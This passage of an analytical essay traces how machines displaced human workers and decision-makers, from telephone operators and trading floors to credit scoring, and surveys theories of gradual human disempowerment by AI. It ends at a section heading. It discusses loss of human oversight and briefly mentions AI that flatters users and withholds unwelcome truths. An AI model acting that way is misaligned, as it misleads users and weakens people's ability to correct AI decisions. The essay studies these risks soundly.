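Across the country, the change was slow, though it was made up of many abrupt local job losses. Engineers invented automatic switching in the 1880s, and AT&T took nearly a century to replace manual switching, as Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) describe in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*. Dial telephones made up 32 percent of its network in 1930 and 60 percent in 1940, and the last manual exchanges closed in 1978.

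The company automated because its network was growing. Every new subscriber could call all the existing ones, so the number of possible connections grew much faster than the number of customers, and manual switching became increasingly expensive. Large cities generally automated first. The Great Depression reduced investment and slowed automation, and copper shortages during the Second World War halted it.

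In *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), the same economists used AT&T's archives and local newspapers to date the changeovers. They focused on 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940. Similar cities often switched at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939. They compared census records from before and after each changeover, using the other cities as a control group, and found that the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent.

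To find out what happened to the women who lost these jobs, Feigenbaum and Gross had to follow them through marriages and name changes. They used family trees on a genealogy website to trace about one in six operators to the next census, and adjusted for differences between the women they found and those they didn't. They then compared the operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods, in cities that had switched and cities that had not.

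Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were about 8 percentage points less likely than other operators to still be in the job, a drop of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Operators who still had a job were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. Up to 40 percent of operators left every year anyway, so the effects were smaller than they would have been if operators had usually stayed for life.

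A government survey from the time followed 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found jobs in other industries, often after a period of unemployment and for lower pay. The remaining 27 had no job, though some may have chosen to stop working.

Young women who reached working age after the changeover did much better. Feigenbaum and Gross measured the effect on white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group AT&T mostly hired from. Operator jobs equal to 0.66 percent of the group disappeared, but the share in work barely changed (+0.03 percentage points). The margin of error is about 0.8 points either way, so the census data don't firmly rule out a fall as large as the job losses.

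The growth of other occupations makes such a fall less likely. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in secretarial work rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurant work by 0.8. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer hired. But restaurant jobs paid less, and the youngest women were the most likely to end up in them.

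This recovery depended on the local economy. In the cities where the early years of the Depression were most severe, young women's employment fell after a changeover, and it fell further where the slump had been deeper. The Depression slowed the installation of the machines but made it harder for the people they replaced to find other work.

### Young workers and generative AI

AI could affect a much wider range of jobs than telephone switching did. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen analyse records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They find no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

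The first version of the study found a 13 percent decline for young workers in data up to mid-2025, according to Derek Thompson's *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People Just Got Stronger*. The most exposed occupations included software development and customer service, while the less exposed included home health care. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap has widened steadily since then. So far, this looks more like gradual displacement than a sudden loss.

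The 19 percent figure compares young people's employment in exposed and less exposed occupations, so it is not an unemployment rate. Suppose each group of occupations would have employed 100 young people, but ten who would have taken exposed jobs take less exposed ones instead. Employment is then 90 in the exposed group and 110 in the other, a gap of 18 percent, although nobody is out of work. Young women made a similar move from switchboards to offices and restaurants. To measure the harm, researchers would need to follow individuals, as Feigenbaum and Gross did with the operators.

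Fortune (2026) reports that critics challenged the Stanford finding as soon as it appeared. One alternative explanation is the sharp rise in interest rates that began in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Higher rates make expansion more expensive, and firms that stop expanding often cut hiring before they lay anyone off. This would hurt young people most, because many are looking for their first job.

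In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that interest rates affect overall employment but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell disproportionately. Interest rates would be a convincing explanation only if they had affected exposed occupations more than others, for example because software firms had relied more on low-interest loans. A useful test would compare exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firms, which face the same borrowing costs.

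Even a large effect on young workers could be hard to see in national figures. If young people in exposed occupations held 2 percent of all jobs, a 19 percent gap would equal about 0.4 percent of total employment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which publishes monthly updates of the payroll data, attributes the small overall change to stable employment among older workers and in less exposed occupations.

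One possible reason experienced workers have kept their jobs is that AI may not yet be able to do what they do. Imas and colleagues describe steady or rising demand for experienced managers who can direct complex work across teams, and note that current AI systems are still poor at coordinating with one another. If this explains why experienced workers have kept their jobs, their advantage could shrink as AI systems get better at coordinating.

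Alternatively, employers may find it easier to leave a junior post empty than to dismiss an existing employee, much as American horse breeders cut back long before farmers gave up their working animals. If so, experienced workers might be more vulnerable in a recession, when dismissals are easier to justify. The telephone changeovers suggest that young people would also be more vulnerable then, because those shut out of exposed occupations would have fewer other jobs to move into.

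## Cases in which machines have already taken over human decisions

Employment figures may not show a loss of control, because a person can keep a job after a machine has taken over its decisions. Financial trading has some of the best records of this. A trade involves several decisions: what to buy or sell, how fast to send the order to the market, and which buyer deals with which seller at what price. In the contest over German bond futures, a machine took over only the last one.

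### How London's trading floor lost German bond futures

A Bund future is a contract to buy or sell ten-year German government bonds at an agreed price on a later date. The London International Financial Futures and Options Exchange (LIFFE) introduced it in 1988 on a trading floor where dealers shouted prices to each other. In 1990, a group of German banks founded a rival exchange in Frankfurt, the Deutsche Terminbörse (DTB), which later became part of Eurex. Its traders entered orders at terminals, and a computer matched them.

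The table shows each exchange's share of trading in Bund futures. The March 1998 figure comes from Euromoney and the others from Pirrong's *Bund for Glory, or It's a Long Way to Tip a Market* (2005).

| Date | LIFFE (floor) | DTB (electronic) |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 76% | 24% |
| January 1997 | about 65% | about 35% |
| December 1997 | 60% | 40% |
| January 1998 | under 50% | over 50% |
| March 1998 | just over 30% | close to 70% |
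| June 1998 | under 18% | over 82% |
| July 1998 | under 5% | over 95% |
| October 1998 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Newspapers reported a higher LIFFE share for mid-1997. The Independent put it at 70 percent, and *Battle of the bourses* (Callaway, 1998) put it at 75 percent. By their figures, the share had fallen to about 30 percent by March 1998 and 10 percent by June.

In Pirrong's figures, DTB's odds rose by about a quarter during 1997, then at least 28-fold in the next seven months, which a constant advantage cannot explain. Traders prefer the exchange where most others trade, because a large order moves the price less there. This preference protects the incumbent until the challenger gets close to its size, and then works against the incumbent. The Lotka–Volterra equations have a similar tipping point when a and b are both above 1.

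Pirrong estimated the cost of trading 100 contracts on each exchange, including fees and the trade's effect on the price. In October 1997, LIFFE was still cheaper by about $4 per contract, but by November the costs were nearly equal. In January 1998, DTB capped its fees, so larger traders paid nothing for extra trades, and its market share rose by 17 percentage points in a month. LIFFE did not cut its own fees until 27 March. Pirrong's method probably exaggerates the cost differences for large trades, but his estimates suggest that the timing of DTB's cut mattered, because the same cut under June 1997 market conditions would have left DTB more expensive for all but fairly small trades.

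DTB had help getting that close. German members did 81 percent of its trading in 1997, and the largest of them were the banks that owned it. Their orders kept the exchange going while London was still the cheaper place to trade, much like the outside supply of seed in Catford and colleagues' model. From March 1997, terminals in the United States brought in more orders.

Pirrong expects such takeovers to be rare, because they require the challenger to have its own supply of orders and the incumbent to be slow to respond. When Eurex later tried to win US Treasury futures from the Chicago Board of Trade, the Board cut its fees just before the launch. Eurex attracted only a trivial share in its first months.

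Pirrong's explanation does not involve a financial crisis. In March 1998, LIFFE was planning to have an electronic system running alongside its floor by the end of 1999, according to The Independent. By June, it had moved the date up to spring 1999, and traders in the Bund pit had held a moment of silence for their contract. FOW's *NYSE Liffe challenges Eurex with German govt bond futures* reports that LIFFE's successor planned to offer German government bond futures again, fifteen years after the loss. By then it too was an electronic exchange. People at screens still chose what to buy and what price to accept, but the computer chose their trading partners, and floor traders never regained that decision.

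### The specialists of the New York Stock Exchange

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) used to assign each stock to one person, called a "specialist", who collected orders from brokers on the floor and held an auction to set a price that balanced buy and sell orders. Specialists also had to trade with their own firm's money to soften sudden price moves.

The specialists could overrule the machine when they wanted. A computer already matched small orders, but *Blended Automation* (Beunza and Millo, 2015) reports, from interviews on the floor, that specialists habitually froze it to hold prices still while they finished an auction. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, treated the freezing as an abuse and also accused specialists of trading ahead of their customers. The specialist firms agreed to pay $240 million to settle with the exchange.

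Floor traders handled 70 percent of the NYSE's volume in 1990–91 and 55 percent in 1997, according to Hendershott and Moulton's *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* (2007). Their share was just over 20 percent in June 2006 and under 10 percent a year later. The exchange was also losing business to electronic rivals. Beunza and Millo report that its market share fell from 83 percent in 2003 to 27 percent in 2009, while the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE trading floor empties out as trading moves to electronic exchanges* (2010) gives a third for 2009. The floor therefore faced within-firm and between-firm displacement at the same time.

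Beunza and Millo stress the role of the law. Under Regulation NMS, which the SEC adopted in 2005, other exchanges could ignore the NYSE's prices unless it executed orders automatically. The new standard was under one second, while a specialist could take 30 seconds to hold an auction. People at the exchange told Beunza and Millo that it automated because it had to. But the floor had lost most of its share before the rule could have had much effect, so regulation probably finished a displacement that was well under way. The exchange also had practical reasons to automate. In an account quoted by Markets Media, managers concluded that clerks could not type fast enough to keep up with the growing number of orders.

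The New York Stock Exchange introduced its "Hybrid" system one group of stocks at a time between October 2006 and January 2007, which let Hendershott and Moulton measure what the floor had contributed. They compared 500 of its stocks with 500 similar ones on Nasdaq, an all-electronic exchange. Floor traders' share of volume fell from 15 percent in the month before a stock switched to 11 percent in the month after. Orders went through faster, but trading became more expensive and short-lived price swings grew. Hendershott and Moulton think the floor had kept costs down because people who met every day had reason to cooperate.

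Under Hybrid, when a stock's price moved past a preset limit, automatic trading in that stock stopped and a human specialist held an auction. This rule replaced people's own decisions about when to interrupt the computer. Just after Hybrid was introduced, automatic trading was available 98.9 percent of the time, and in February 2007 the exchange loosened the limits.

Specialists could not keep up with the computer during normal trading. One complained that "the order walks away from you". In November 2008, the exchange renamed them designated market makers and gave them algorithms of their own. One of them told Beunza and Millo that he used to buy on a gut feeling about the pattern of orders. His algorithm now bought whenever the price moved more than three dollars from its average. The specialists' share of trading more than tripled between 2007 and 2009, to 13 percent, but algorithms did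 the trading for most of the day. The specialists still used their own judgement in the auctions at the opening and close of trading, and during the rare interruptions in between.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The American stock market was already falling on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 because investors were worried about European government debt. At 2:32 pm, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. A person had decided to sell, but an algorithm controlled the pace, aiming for 9 percent of the trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarises the official investigation.

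High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them. Their trading raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly among themselves, but increased their holdings by only about 200. Meanwhile, standing offers to buy the futures had shrunk from $6 billion that morning to $58 million.

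At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied and then began to recover, although the fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51.

By then the disruption had spread to individual shares. Many firms' trading systems had shut down automatically because prices were moving strangely, and staff had to decide whether the data were wrong or some disaster had happened. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could manage only a few securities. With so few real offers left, computers matched some orders with placeholder prices of a penny or $100,000 that nobody had expected to use.

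People then overruled the machines. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Investors who had sold at, say, 50 percent below the 2:40 price did not have their trades cancelled.

The NYSE floor did not have to cancel any trades, but the NYSE's electronic exchange, Arca, which had no floor, did. The floor's price limits were triggered more than 70,000 times that day, compared with about 50 on a normal day, and each time trading switched from automatic to the floor. Procter & Gamble's shares fell to $39 elsewhere but only to $56 on the floor. Beunza and Millo credit the market makers' duty to keep trading and the brokers' ability to recognise that no news justified the fall.

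Much of this evidence comes from the NYSE's executives and lawyers, who had an interest in the floor looking useful. The evidence also does not separate the effect of human judgement from the effect of slowing down. People could not have thought carefully about 70,000 interruptions in a day, and the five-second pause in the futures market seems to have helped without anyone making a decision.

Regulators mostly chose to automate pauses in trading. From June 2010, trading in a large company's shares stopped for five minutes if the price had moved by 10 percent in the previous five minutes. In April 2013, a system called limit up-limit down began to replace these halts. It blocks trades outside a moving band of prices and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) made the system permanent and cited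 evidence that fewer trades had needed cancelling since it began.

The crash therefore led to people having more time to step in, but it did not return ordinary trading to them. Since late 2017, trading in a paused stock has resumed only after the exchange that lists it holds an auction. *What the NYSE Floor Closure Means*, by SIFMA, a trade association of securities firms, describes people on the floor as important mainly at the opening and close and when a company first sells its shares. When the pandemic closed the floor in March 2020, trading on the exchange continued electronically.

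### From loan officers to credit scores

Lending decisions moved to machines more gradually. Loan officers used to judge applicants from interviews, paperwork and local knowledge. With a scorecard, the lender gives applicants points for facts such as a record of paying on time, and approves those whose total passes a cut-off. In the United States, Fair Isaac introduced its general-purpose FICO score in 1989. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, launched automated systems for assessing whole applications in 1995.

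*Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (Gates, Perry and Zorn, 2002) compared Freddie Mac's system with human underwriters. The system predicted defaults more accurately, so it could approve more applicants without more defaults. This gave lenders an obvious reason to switch to it, though Freddie Mac had an interest in the result.

Loan officers usually kept some power to overrule the score. They could approve an applicant who scored below the cut-off (a low-side override) or reject one who scored above it (a high-side override). Lenders limit and track overrides because frequent ones would undo the consistency they wanted from a scorecard. They rarely publish the figures, so it is hard to say how often officers overruled the score. In mortgage lending, automated systems cleared the easy applications and sent doubtful ones to a human underwriter.

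The mortgage crisis of 2007–09 exposed a weakness in relying on credit scores. Before the crisis, lenders could sell loans made with little proof of income much more easily if the borrower had a FICO score of at least 620. Borrowers just above and just below that line should have been almost equally risky, but Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, found that those just above it defaulted more often. They concluded that lenders checked these borrowers less carefully because they expected to sell the loans. Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, argue that lenders were instead following a rule of thumb about the score itself. Under either explanation, lenders accepted a passing score in place of a closer review by a person.

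After the crisis, the United States required mortgage lenders to verify that borrowers could repay. The rule, which took effect in January 2014, changed the information used in lending decisions more than it changed who made them. For several years, it gave favourable legal treatment to most loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac would buy, and lenders generally ran a loan through the automated systems to find out whether it qualified.

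### Prescriptions and computer code

A machine can also take over a decision in planned stages. Suppose a regulator lets an AI system prescribe acne creams without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

For the first 100 patients, a physician can stop a prescription before the patient receives it. From the 101st patient on, the AI makes the decision, and a physician can only correct it after it takes effect. After the 500th patient, physicians don't see most of the decisions unless the weekly sample is large.

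The early stages are better at catching common mistakes than rare ones. A mistake that affects one patient in 100 has a 63 percent chance of occurring at least once among the first 100 patients. For a mistake that affects one in 1,000, the chance is about 10 percent among the first 100 and 39 percent among the first 500. Accepting that risk is sensible for acne creams, but the same schedule would give much weaker protection for drugs with rare but fatal side effects.

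The first 100 patients would also show how often physicians disagree with the AI. Physicians who change one prescription in ten are still making decisions that matter. If they change none, the AI may be very good, or the physicians may have stopped looking closely, and only an independent check of the same cases could distinguish these explanations.

Software raises the same problem at a much larger scale, because AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. A record of approvals would not show whether programmers still decide what goes into a product. They do if they read each change and send some back, even if AI wrote every line. But if they approve changes because the automated tests passed, they have left the decision to the tests, and perhaps to the AI that wrote them.

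Careful review is harder to sustain as the amount of code grows. If AI triples the number of changes and a company keeps the same reviewers, each change gets a third of the attention. The NYSE's managers faced a similar problem when orders came in faster than clerks could handle them, and they let the computer execute orders without waiting for a person.

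## Theories of how AI could displace human decision-makers

Exchanges and lenders automated one kind of decision at a time, while people kept control of most others. Two recent theories consider what could happen once AI can do most kinds of work. Kulveit and colleagues ask how people could lose influence over society as a whole. Imas and colleagues ask when firms would stop employing people and whether they would do so gradually or suddenly.

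### Why institutions might stop serving people

The gradual disempowerment argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote, shop and protest, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human work and cooperation.
2. AI will become a better or cheaper substitute for people in almost all of these roles, and competition will reward the firms and states that use it.
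3. As institutions come to need people less, people will find it harder to steer them.
4. Lost influence in the economy, the culture or the state will lead to further losses in the other two.

In one theory, people could permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that institutions serve people because they need people. In the economy, firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because they can work. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70 percent of American GDP and payment for work at about 60 percent. If AI did the work, the money now paid to workers would go to whoever owned or controlled the AI. The shift could also begin early, because firms and students have less reason to pay for training in work they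 expect AI to take over. American horse breeders cut back early for a similar reason.

Governments rely on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. The best evidence that this reliance matters comes from "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income and tend to answer less to their citizens. But Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, so the need for citizens' taxes cannot be the only thing that keeps a government accountable.

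In the past, a cultural idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. AI systems could keep such an idea in circulation no matter what happened to its human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues expect that attempts to protect people in one area will weaken them in another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people can still buy what they need, but they now rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Companies can also spend their profits on changing laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

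In the milder version of this future, people grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks, so rising living standards would not show that people were still in charge. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy. Either outcome could in principle be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules, and that disempowerment is permanent only if they also lose any realistic way to regain influence. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen if governments used AI to predict and suppress protest. That is the most speculative step, because every government so far has needed people to carry out its orders.

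The argument leaves open how good AI would have to become and how fast the losses would follow. A formal model can at least show what the answers depend on for employment.

### How AI could replace workers gradually or suddenly

Imas, Koh and Legg, researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguish competence, which is how well a firm's members do their tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work together. Coordination determines how large a firm can grow before it becomes unwieldy.

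Their example has two tasks, coding and writing. A firm's competence, L, is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills at the two, so a weakness in either holds the firm back. A coder with a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8 working alone, as does a writer with the reverse. A firm with equal numbers of each averages 5 on both tasks, so its competence is 5. An AI system with a skill of 3 at both tasks would therefore outperform either specialist working alone but lose to a balanced team that coordinated equally well.

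Output per member in a firm of m members is

L·exp[1.75m/(1 + m)]·(1 + m)^(c − 1)

where c is the members' average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the cost of keeping everyone working together. Output per member peaks when m = 1.75/(1 − c) − 1. The specialists have a coordination of 0.75, so their best firm has six members. At 0.85 the best size is about 11, at 0.96 it is about 43, and above 1 a bigger firm is always more productive.

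The economy has twelve specialists, six of each kind, and two human coordinators. Nobody will work for less than it costs to run one copy of the AI. Imas and colleagues then improve the AI in two ways.

| | AI gets better at the tasks | AI gets better at coordinating |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Skill at both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4 | Coordination rises from 0.80 to 1.04 |
| What stays fixed | Coordination at 0.96 | Skill at both tasks at 4 |
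| Where specialists work at first | In a firm that also uses AI | In firms without AI |
| Specialists employed at first | 4.58 | 12 |
| How they lose their jobs | Continuously, reaching zero near a skill of 3.30 | All at once, near a coordination of 0.85 |

In the gradual example, specialists raise the mixed firm's competence but lower its average coordination. As the AI's skill rises, the specialists add less competence, so the firm employs fewer of them (the model allows fractions of a person). When the AI's skill reaches about 3.30, the specialists' skill no longer makes up for their poorer coordination, and the firm becomes AI-only. This within-firm displacement starts after the mixed firm has formed, so the example does not show how the other seven or so specialists lost their places.

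In the sudden example, AI-only firms displace human firms. A six-person human firm produces 13.8 units per worker. By the formula above, the best AI-only firm produces about 12.2 units per copy when coordination is 0.80 and overtakes the human firm at about 0.85. Since a worker now costs at least as much as a copy, no human firm can compete, and specialist employment drops from twelve to zero.

In both examples, the specialists lose their last jobs to an AI system that is still worse at the tasks than a balanced human team. Someone who compared AI with individual people, or even with teams, on task skill alone would therefore be wrong about when the specialists lose these jobs.

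In a more general version of the model, with one type of worker, the pattern depends on whether mixing people and AI raises or lowers output per member. Suppose people and AI cost the same, and all-human and all-AI firms each produce 10 units per member. If a half-and-half firm produces 12, firms do better by mixing and can adjust the mix gradually as AI improves. Output per member, plotted against the share of people, then forms an arch, or concave curve. If a half-and-half firm produces only 8, the curve sags in the middle and is convex, so people and AI work in separate firms. All the human firms then survive until AI firms become slightly more productive, at which point they fail together.

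The curve tends to arch when people and AI are good at different tasks and coordinate equally well. It can sag when one side coordinates much better, because adding the side that coordinates worse limits how far the firm can grow. The arch can become a sag as AI coordination improves, so a gradual loss of jobs could come before a sudden one. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts a similar order, in which people compete first against teams of people and AI assistants and only later against AI systems working on their own.

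Pay can fall before employment does. In the original illustration, people will work for a quarter of what an AI copy costs. When an AI system matches the average person working alone, nobody loses their job, but the specialists' pay falls by 30 percent. Because their labour is so cheap, the specialists keep their jobs in the smaller of the model's two markets even when the AI has just become better than they are at everything. Low cost also kept horses on American farms for longer.

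Imas and colleagues stress that these are results of the model's assumptions, not forecasts. They chose the numbers for illustration and call the production formula "a little 'ad hoc'". The human firms in the sudden example are all alike, so they fail at the same point, whereas real firms differ and would fail at different times. The model also measures progress in AI capability, not years. If one new AI system raised skill from 3 to 3.3, the "gradual" loss could happen as fast as firms could reorganise.

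Existing AI systems seem to coordinate poorly. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that the output of a team of AI agents grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the team raises output by only 39 to 60 percent. In the model, this power equals the coordination score, which would put these systems below the 0.85 of the sudden example. But the estimates exclude the value of finishing sooner, which is a major reason for using many agents. Imas and colleagues see the clearest disruption so far in online freelancing, where coordination matters least and both the number of jobs and earnings have fallen.

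The model covers only the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument, and it tracks jobs rather than who makes decisions. A mixed firm might keep people on only to approve what AI has chosen, and an AI-only firm might still have a human owner who makes the important choices.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, such as resistance from workers. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. The workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier protesters did. Jedlička also expects the European Union, China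 and the United States to follow different paths, because their laws and institutions differ.

He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology arrives, so a forecast that people will lose control might help prevent that loss.

These are good reasons to doubt that displacement would be smooth, since strikes, bans and riots could delay it or reverse it in some places. They are weaker reasons to doubt that it would eventually happen. Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect, and that suppressing a revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also thinks events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them.

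Kulveit and colleagues consider opposing forces, including mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms against relying on AI too much. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies gain more by evading a limit the more it costs them, and countries that hold back may lose ground to those that do not. The two sides mainly disagree about which forces are stronger, and neither measures them.

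### Does the argument depend on misaligned AI?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply on an online forum, Tom Davidson argues that the convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers or users do not want.

If AI systems do what their owners want, the money that once went to wages goes to their human owners instead. The owners can have AI invest that money for them, and as the main customers they still shape what culture AI produces. Truthful AI advisers could warn the leaders of a few governments and AI companies that they were losing control, and those leaders are few enough to agree on a response. Davidson also expects that a slow problem would leave time for solutions. He guesses that a world where everyone loses power despite well-aligned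 AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

In the comments on the post, Jan Kulveit replies that owners depend on a state to enforce their property rights, and that formal ownership can become meaningless. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. Another commenter objects that kings did not lose this power peacefully, since Charles I was beheaded after defying Parliament and James II was overthrown. The monarchy is therefore a poor example of displacement without conflict. The English landed aristocracy, which Kulveit and colleagues mention in their paper, is a better one. It owned a great deal when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs, because owning land did not give it control of the new industries.

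One of the paper's co-authors adds that competition could leave people with misaligned AI even if researchers solved the technical problem of aligning it. If a safer AI system performs worse, companies that choose it may lose to companies that don't.

Davidson also tries to build the strongest case against his own position. He argues that customers might prefer AI that flatters them, so companies would stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths, and nobody would receive a clear warning. He found this argument more convincing than he expected but still thinks such large changes are unlikely.

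Davidson agrees with the paper that most people could lose power, but disagrees about whether the last few would lose it too. Most human decision-makers would be displaced either way, although a world run by a few people would be very different from one run by nobody. Davidson also thinks that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good for people, because it might judge better than they do. Displacement therefore need not be harmful, though it would leave people with fewer ways to correct a bad decision.

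His hope that people could respond as problems emerge is less secure, because slow change gives people time only if they can see it happening. An incumbent's sales can keep rising for years after a better rival arrives, and in the sudden example above, everyone loses their jobs at once, with no earlier losses to warn people.

### How people differ from earlier incumbents

People can own AI systems, write the rules those systems operate under and agree to keep new ones out. Red squirrels had no equivalent powers over grey squirrels, so people are less likely to be completely displaced.

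Ownership protects people's income better than their role in making decisions. The specialist firms on the New York Stock Exchange won back some trading by adopting algorithms, but the algorithms then made most of the trades.

Rules can protect human decision-makers by reserving a decision for them. Such rules work best where the business cannot move elsewhere. Even if London's futures exchange had required its members to keep trading on the floor, trading in German bond futures would still have gone to Frankfurt. A criminal court does not face this problem, because defendants cannot take their cases to a faster court abroad.

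Governments can also agree to hold back together, which competing companies often cannot legally do. The history of firms may therefore understate what people could achieve. But such agreements are hard to check. Davidson notes that one country might need to examine another's training data and code before trusting its AI to keep a promise, and the other might refuse for fear of giving away an advantage.

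Foresight gives human decision-makers only a limited advantage, because incumbent firms had it too. Kodak and Seagate both developed the new technology in their industries early but had reasons to protect their existing business. With AI, human decision-makers have no shared position to defend, and those who see the change coming often gain from speeding it up. A manager who replaces loan officers with software keeps their own job and may save the bank from a competitor with lower costs.

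AI can displace human decision-makers faster than most invading species displace their competitors. An invading species usually has to survive while it is rare, but companies install AI wherever they expect it to be profitable, and investors can cover the losses.

Copying AI systems also removes the delay of training each decision-maker. A person needs years of training to become a good underwriter, but a company can run a thousand copies of a capable AI system as soon as it has the computers. An improvement can also reach every copy at once, while people have to learn it one by one. If AI's advantage keeps growing as a result, AI will displace human decision-makers faster than it would if that advantage stayed constant.

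However, after copying software, a company still has to reorganise to use it, which can be slow. AT&T, for example, took nearly a century to automate all its telephone exchanges. Imas and colleagues list regulation, limited capacity, rigid contracts and competition between AI providers as factors that slow the growth of AI firms. People can also use AI to improve their own work, which may keep them competitive for longer, but they may come to rely on its judgement.

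The range of tasks AI can do may matter more than its speed. Young women who could no longer become telephone operators found work in offices and restaurants, but farm horses had no other work to move into. If AI improves at many kinds of work at once, people could lose several alternative kinds of work at about the same time.

Unlike a species, people can plan ahead so that they are able to take decisions back from AI. For example, a hospital could have some of its doctors regularly diagnose patients without AI. Those doctors would be a reserve, as the red squirrels on Anglesey were for mainland Wales, and could take over diagnosis again if the AI turned out to be wrong.

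## Measurements that could give early warning of human displacement

Planning ahead helps only if people notice displacement while they can still reverse it. Seven measurements could help them notice it in time. For each measurement, the table gives a past case and the warning the measurement provided.

| Measurement | Past case | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| The challenger's relative growth rate | Tractors on American farms | Tractors' odds grew by 19 percent a year in the 1920s, and tractors supplied most pulling power by 1940 |
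| Shrinking refuges | Steam locomotives | The weakest designs started getting stronger in 1921, four decades before builders stopped making new ones |
| Falling recruitment | Farm horses | Breeding had collapsed by the mid-1920s, but most farms needed horses until about 1940 |
| Overrides and time for review | New York Stock Exchange specialists | Little, because the floor had lost most of its trading before the one-second standard arrived |
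| Spending on the challenger | Tractors | Tractors supplied at least 70 percent of newly acquired power from the mid-1920s, while animals still provided 60 percent of the total in 1930 |
| Market share of firms using the challenger | German bond futures | The electronic exchange went from 40 percent to over 95 percent in seven months |
| Ability to manage without the challenger | Garry oak meadows | None in advance, but the test showed that removing the introduced grasses would not bring the native plants back |

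These signals look more reliable in hindsight than they would have at the time. Nobody has counted how often they appeared without displacement following. For instance, horse breeders also cut back in the mid-1890s, and horse numbers then rose for two more decades.

### The growth of AI's share

To measure AI's growth rate, a bank could record whether a person or an AI system settled each loan application and track AI's odds, the ratio of AI decisions to human ones, over time. Electric cars in Britain illustrate the calculation. *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point* (Boulton, Buxton and Lenton, 2025) reports that electric cars attracted 0.9 percent of enquiries on the car-selling website Auto Trader in 2019, 3.5 percent in 2022 and 7 percent in 2023. Their odds grew by about 59 percent a year until 2022 and slightly more than doubled the next year, so their advantage was increasing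 while their share was still small.

A challenger's slow growth rate can be falsely reassuring when the incumbent benefits from already being established. The odds of Frankfurt's electronic exchange rose by only about a quarter in 1997, just before it took almost the whole market. A challenger that will eventually win can even have a negative growth rate, as the less fit *E. coli* lineage did. The bank should therefore also test each new AI system and its own loan officers on the same past applications to see whether the gap between them is closing.

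The records also have to identify who really decided. If the bank lists the officer who clicked "approve" as the decision-maker, AI's recorded share of decisions will stay at zero no matter how much the officers rely on it. No comparable series exists for human decisions in general, and *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) notes that there are no widely accepted metrics for tracking the loss of human decision-making.

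### Refuges and the people who enter them

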